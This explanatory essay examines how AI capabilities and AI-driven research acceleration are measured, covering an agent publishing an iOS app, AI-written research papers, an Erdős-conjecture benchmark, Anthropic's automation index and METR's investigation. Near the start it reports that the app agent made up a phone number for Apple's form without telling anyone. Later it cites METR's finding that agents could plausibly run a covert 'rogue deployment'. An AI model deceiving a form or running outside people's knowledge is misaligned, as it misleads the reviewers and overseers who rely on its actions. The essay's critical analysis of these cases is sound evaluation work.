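People intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable, either because Apple's rules required a person, as with two-factor authentication, or because OpenClaw crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it asked for help when it couldn't find login details it had already received. It then found a stored key and carried on without logging in.

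The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple's approval is therefore good evidence that the agent could pass the review, but weak evidence that it could make a good app.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the login details but not with the phone number. The researchers may have encouraged this by telling the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the app, so anyone who looked only at the outcome would have missed the deception.

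According to the logs, the agent also saved money without being told to. During the wait, it handed the status checks to subagents (extra copies of the model that handle part of a job) and began keeping shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

Publishing the logs and costs answers some of the usual objections to such experiments. Sceptics who suspect that people did the hard parts can read what each intervention involved. They can also dispute a classification, for example by blaming the agent's set-up for the OpenClaw crash. The cost breakdown shows that the high price came from an inefficient way of waiting, so a spammer could probably publish apps for much less than $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the risk of spam four weeks before they published.

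One run is too few to estimate the agent's success rate precisely or to rank models, even with logs. A single success makes a success rate far below 5% unlikely, but any higher rate remains plausible. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

Real websites change too, so a model that attempts the task next year may face different forms or stricter reviewers. It may also find the published logs of the first attempt and follow them. Publishing the logs helps others check the original result, but it makes later comparisons harder to interpret.

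The remaining problem is that experimenters report their own results. Readers can use published logs to check whether a run happened as described, though they may miss things when the logs of a long task are very large. But the logs of one success don't show how many failures went unreported. Experimenters could solve most of this problem by announcing each task before running it and publishing the result whatever the outcome.

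### Unpublished research questions

The app experiment had a clear test of success, because Apple either publishes an app or doesn't. Research has no such test, so evaluators have mostly either given agents a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run, or submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous peer review.

Peer review is a noisy measure. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted. If each of 20 papers had a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one got in would be 88%.

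Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

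They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first, Personas, examines whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's internal parameters. The second, TabPFN, covers how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions worse.

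Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw for up to six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The authors gave Personas 2 out of 6 (reject) and TabPFN 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The agents did all of the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

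The agents went wrong in what they did with those ideas. Kirgis and colleagues describe five kinds of failure:

- **Poor judgement about what is publishable.** The agents tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and treated the negative results as important findings. In TabPFN, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "proof by example".
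- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents had access to automated reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. Instead of redesigning an experiment, they added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Failure to start again.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left, but never tried a fundamentally different one.
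- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
- **Forgetting instructions.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But many of their criticisms don't depend on taste. For example, the Personas agent trained a model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting such words. An outsider can see, without knowing who wrote the paper, that this measure may be circular.

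The researchers intervened three times, to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. These interventions should have helped the agents, so they don't weaken the negative result. The fault in OpenClaw is a better reason for doubt, because the fix made the agent restart with only a short summary and its files, 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the Personas run. Kirgis and colleagues think the restarts mattered little, since the two papers failed in similar ways.

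To check whether the harness had caused the problems, they repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. Sol did better in using a real dataset that suited the problem, but it too produced no original contribution and ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

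This makes a fault specific to OpenClaw an unlikely explanation, but the sample is tiny. If agents could write acceptable papers 30% of the time, the median forecast in the survey, they would get two rejections in a row 49% of the time. The detailed reviews and logs are therefore much better evidence than the number of rejections. Outsiders can check only some of them, because the TabPFN paper was still unpublished and Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs.

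The experiment also didn't test what a capable researcher could have done with the same question in six days. The agents' papers had to meet the standard of work that took its authors months. The task may have contributed to one of the failures, because it required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

The experimenters' views could affect how they read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues say in the paper that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had fixed on an idea too early. They all accepted that the papers were bad, so the disagreement matters mainly for predicting whether the next model will do better. Both models are now out of date, and Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, wasn't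 tested because Anthropic had limited its ability to do AI research.

The automated reviewer consistently refused to accept the agents' drafts. This is promising because developers could use a reviewer that recognises good research to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have given the same result.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

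In mathematics, evaluators can combine an open research question with an automatic grader. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that nobody had proved or disproved as of August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting from 652 that were still open. If a person solved any of the 68, the solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

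The problems have no existing solutions for a model to have memorised. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. The checker runs separately from the agent and confirms that the proof is of the original statement, so the agent can't succeed by proving a different one.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark with Bloom, then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five:

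| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, no two selections from 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to the same total. The largest of the first $n$ powers of two is $2^{n-1}$. Mathematicians had found sets of $n$ numbers with a somewhat smaller largest number, but Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never be less than some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by proving that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is less than that fraction of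 $2^n$.

One of Astra's solutions to this conjecture came from the benchmark run but doesn't count towards the score because it exceeded the cost limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used an older model's prices, which meant each attempt could cost nearly twice as much as intended. When Epoch AI recalculated the costs, this solution came to $405. Readers can see from the published costs why the score is two rather than three.

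The scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. If Astra and Fable 5.1 were equally good and each solution were equally likely to come from either, one or the other would get both solutions half the time. Astra's further attempts are much stronger evidence, because it solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time. A model of equal ability would almost certainly have solved them in its single attempt.

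The results with larger budgets also show how much a score can depend on spending. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution that counted. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures produced nothing. These budgets were still limited, so the results don't establish the most that Astra could do.

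Requiring a proof in Lean may make models look worse at mathematics than they are. A model may find a correct argument that relies on well-known results missing from Lean's library, and then have to prove those results from scratch. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

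By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A quarter of the list was therefore solved within three months, although the best benchmark score was 3%. The two figures measure different things, because the first includes solutions from anyone, at any price. We can't calculate a success rate from it without knowing how many attempts failed and what they cost. The mathematician Terence Tao made the same complaint about AI's earlier successes in mathematics.

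The published solutions will eventually enter models' training data. Epoch AI deals with this by dropping any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the test fair but discards the conjectures that distinguish the models. On the 51 that remained unsolved in October, Astra would score zero, the same as every other model.

FrontierMath Erdős shows that a benchmark can use problems whose solutions matter outside the test, at least in fields where software can check the answers. But it gives the model a well-defined question. The shadow evaluations tested more of the judgement a researcher needs, such as deciding which experiment would settle a question and when to abandon an idea.

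### How much research does Claude lead?

Researchers can also avoid artificial tasks by studying the work people already give to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The OpenAI and Google figures on task length were such evidence, and measured how often agents succeeded. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, instead measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does.

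The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

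To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels.

Work records are better evidence than opinions. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. But the index relies on Claude's judgement instead of the staff's, and a model may overrate its own contribution. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Outside evaluators could do this too, since Anthropic plans to give them access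 comparable to that of its employees, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the index can rise without the model improving. Suppose a researcher used to approve every step when Claude cleaned a dataset, but now gives one instruction and checks the result. The task moves from AL3 to AL4. Claude may have become more reliable, or the researcher may have become busier or more trusting. Because so much of Anthropic's work is at AL3, a modest change in habits could move many tasks to AL4. The growth from 1% to 26% is probably too large and too fast for habits alone to explain, but the index can't separate the two causes.

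The index doesn't measure the speed of research either. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude made those tasks instant while everything else took as long as before, research would be $1/(1-0.26)$, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more research

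Counts of code have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He still estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, eight times as much code does only four times as much. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

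The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall speedup. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 40 are for writing code, 10 for reviewing it and 50 for planning, meetings and running experiments. If agents write the code eight times as fast, the writing takes 5 hours and the whole project takes 65, a speedup of about 1.5 times. If the agents also produce twice as much code to review, reviewing takes 20 hours and the project takes 75, which reduces the speedup to about 1.3 times. A firm can therefore write far more code without releasing much more software.

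Human review can also hide a model's improvement. At Anthropic, review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If reviewers can approve 100 changes a week and agents already submit 150, a better model that submits 300 won't increase the number merged. The improvement might show up only if reviewers could choose better changes or check each one faster.

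Adoption can have the opposite effect, raising output when the model hasn't changed. If people who use an agent merge five times as much code as those who don't, a firm where the share of staff using it grows from 10% to 80% will triple its output with the same model.

A firm could separate these causes by randomly assigning similar projects to an old or new model, keeping the review process the same, and counting finished experiments or releases as well as lines of code. It would also need to record how long people spent supervising and correcting the agents. The difference between the groups would show how much the new model added under that firm's working conditions. A firm with more reviewers or less experienced staff might get a different result from the same model.

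## Who runs the tests and how the results are described

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research, and many of the scores published when a model launches, come from companies that sell AI models. These companies have reasons to publish some results and leave out others. Outside testers have their own interests, and they usually have much less information than the developer.

| Tester | Access | Source of money | Freedom to publish | What its position favours |
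|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI | everything, including unreleased models | sales and investors | complete | high scores and findings of low risk |
| Ranking firms, such as Artificial Analysis | released models, sometimes early versions | customers and investors | mostly free, except for private tests | frequent new rankings and good relations with developers |
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | anything from released models to company data | mainly donors | depends on the agreement with the developer | findings that make their subject seem important |
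| Academics | mostly released models | universities and grants | free | new or critical findings |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | released models, and others by agreement | taxpayers | depends on agreements and policy | the government's priorities |

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and tokens from developers, according to its *Featured Research*. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page. METR therefore doesn't need fees from developers, though it still depends on them for access.

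A developer can also fund a test in secret. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose FrontierMath score it advertised. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft say that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which goes too far, since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. But readers of the o3 announcement should have been told who had paid for the test.

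Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of misleading scores. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. A table compiled this way combines the scores of several models, so users can't get all of those results from any one of them.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it state of the art in software engineering, mathematics and several other fields. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might later date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI roughly means AI that can learn and reason as broadly as a person.

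ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, commented on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result in OpenAI's announcement, calling Astra the best model his foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change". In a blog post, he wrote that a top score would not prove AGI and that ARC Prize was not claiming Astra was AGI. The statements are compatible, but someone who read only the announcement could easily miss the caveat.

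Some of the arguments that followed were about numbers and can be settled with more information. A draft that OpenAI gave to journalists put the ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, while the published page said 99.9%. ARC Prize's results contain both numbers, the lower one at maximum effort and the higher one at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher score. The choice of harness matters far more, since Astra scored at most 62.7% without OpenAI's memory features.

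OpenAI also changed its figure for Astra's hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed the shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with slightly different prompts, harnesses or computing budgets in search of the highest score. That could explain the ARC-AGI-3 figure, but it is a poor explanation for why OpenAI restored the worse hallucination rate, which looks more like correcting a mistake.

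Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51%. The rate covers only questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 51 wrong and declines the other 49 has a hallucination rate of 51%, even though it answered only 5.1% of all the questions wrongly.

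Live Science says that Artificial Analysis's findings contradict OpenAI's, because Astra scored 61 on the firm's index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and less than Claude Fable 5.1. But the index averages scores on other tests, so it can't contradict a score on a particular one. The 61 must also come from an older version of the index, because when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53. Depending on the version, the index places Astra level with its predecessor or joint first.

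Efficiency is another example. OpenAI said that Astra used far fewer tokens on long, complex tasks, and Artificial Analysis confirmed large savings in software engineering. On general tests, however, Astra used only about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol. It cost about 75% more per task because OpenAI had raised the price per token 2.5-fold.

Rerunning a test can't settle whether Astra is AGI, because people mean different things by the term. If AGI means learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, Astra's results are good evidence for it, at least in closed puzzles with fixed rules. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By that definition, a puzzle score is weak evidence, and Astra's 9.6% on GDPx, the test in simulated workplaces, is more relevant.

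### Credit for a discovery

On 23 September Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Both accounts can be true, since a model can help with a discovery by building on what scientists tell it. If the group is right, though, the result is poor evidence that Claude could have found the system by itself. A full record of the conversations would show what the scientists supplied and what the model added. An evaluator could also give the same model only the literature published before the discovery and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

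### What OpenAI chose to show in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's charts, covering professional work, science, coding, design, law and office automation. One was an internal version of GDPval.

In most of the charts, Anthropic's best scores were close to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. The difference was largest in the first chart, which showed Claude Fable 5.2 at its expensive maximum setting. Some charts included only OpenAI's models.

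Presenting the results with cost next to performance was useful to buyers, who need to see both, but it was also the presentation that made OpenAI look best. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first at maximum effort and found a tie at 62 when Fable ran one setting lower. Epoch AI's index put Astra and Fable level.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can mislead readers even when every score is correct. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten. Either developer can publish only benchmarks on which its model scored higher, making the model appear better at everything. Developers could avoid suspicion of selective reporting by committing to a list of benchmarks before they see the results.

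The charts also didn't show what the model is like to work with. Every, a company of about 30 people that tries models on its own work, said that nobody on its team loved Astra and that Astra's writing was a real step back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the new models needed more work to be nice to use. Some users with hard mathematics problems were delighted. These opinions come from small, self-selected groups, but they concern qualities a buyer would notice within a day.

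Even the name of a test can mislead. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. SemiAnalysis attributes much of Astra's lead to healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz, however, called Astra "pretty misaligned". The score may be accurate, but the test covers only part of what people mean by alignment.

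### Levels of access

Anyone can test a released model, and they can study it more closely if its weights are published. METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. With a closed model, outsiders need the developer's help to run tests before release, switch off safety filters or read the model's private reasoning.

Tests of a model about to be released can still miss a company's most capable model, because companies use some models internally long before releasing them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could read the models' reasoning and received non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents running on these models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",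 in which agents run without people's knowledge. Scores from the public versions of models could not have supported that conclusion.

The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that no redaction hid anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

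In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of outside access at the company:

- **Narrow reviews.** Groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, study a limited question and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
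- **Broader reviews.** Evaluators get more information and can publish without approval.
- **Near-employee access.** Only METR has this so far. Anthropic can't block its reports but can remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation and doesn't have the legal powers of a bank inspector.

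### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR had already begun a separate investigation at Anthropic, under terms that gave the company much broader rights to redact. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, and Mowshowitz quotes long passages in English.

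METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, code and spending on agents. It also saw staff surveys and held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often and collected and analyzed some of the data. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is sensibly wider than the statistical interval, which doesn't account for doubts about the index itself.

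The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The newer models make that argument much harder, but outsiders can't test them because they are unreleased.

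METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's doubling includes all causes, so it doesn't directly contradict that statement. But METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development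 amid slowdown calls*. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its safety threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is different from the pace of a whole company. In METR's wider survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

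A 12-fold gain could speed up overall progress by much less than 12 times. Anthropic's calculation for Mythos Preview implied that doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain. If so, a 12-fold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to the 1.7 above. The match may be a coincidence, since both the survey and the assumed relationship are uncertain.

METR's estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR used, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.6 times. The estimate is also a ratio of slopes on an index whose points may not represent equal steps in capability. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models'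 real-world effects.

METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more detailed information.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, but readers can't easily reinterpret it themselves.

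This was a big change from METR's earlier work with Anthropic. METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by the company in October 2025 and found the redactions justified on balance. The later investigation covered how Anthropic improves its models, which is what its competitors would most like to know.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to let only one outside group see them. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the full report in confidence and say whether it reaches the same conclusions. Mowshowitz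 wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, even though Anthropic had cooperated with METR. METR's researchers also hadn't expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. But METR raised money partly to track AI's role in its own improvement, and a finding of rapid acceleration makes that work seem more urgent. Anthropic's interests are mixed too, because fast progress might attract investors to its planned share sale but also alarm regulators. Outsiders have good grounds to believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but the figure of two is an informed estimate that they can't yet check.

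Other people soon drew much bolder conclusions. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. In an introduction to the German text, the editor Patrick Wood thought it significant that the report uses the word "acceleration" 153 times, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's capabilities to three months. METR's report makes neither forecast.

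### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must try to make them misbehave. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

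These rules govern how developers measure capability, especially together with the code of practice, which calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. But the Act doesn't specify a benchmark, a harness or a minimum number of runs, so two developers could both comply and still publish scores that aren't comparable.

The AI Act also has rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules apply to a product in a particular use, so testing under them wouldn't reveal the most a frontier model can do. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

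The main US state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. METR's *Notes* page lists them alongside the EU's code in a guide for AI companies' staff. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly. Unless the auditor can also reject a poor method, a developer could pass the audit with a saturated benchmark or a harness that limits the model's performance.

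Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These commitments don't set a standard for measuring capability, and no court can enforce them.

### What should accompany a score

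Since no rule yet guarantees comparable scores, readers have to look for the details themselves. Any published score should state the harness, effort setting, cost and number of runs, just as an agent's score should. At a minimum, readers should also find:

- the exact model and the date of the test, and whether the public can use that version;
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the developer could change or withhold the result;
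- the number of tasks and a margin of error;
- a note of any unpublished benchmark results or redacted evidence;
- a plain description of the tasks, so that readers can judge any broader claim about ability.

Much of this fits in a few sentences. For Astra's best-known result, OpenAI could have written: "ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 non-public puzzle games, once at each of six effort settings. With our memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and each run cost $17,332 to $23,457. Without them, its best score was 62.7%. A perfect score would not prove general intelligence."
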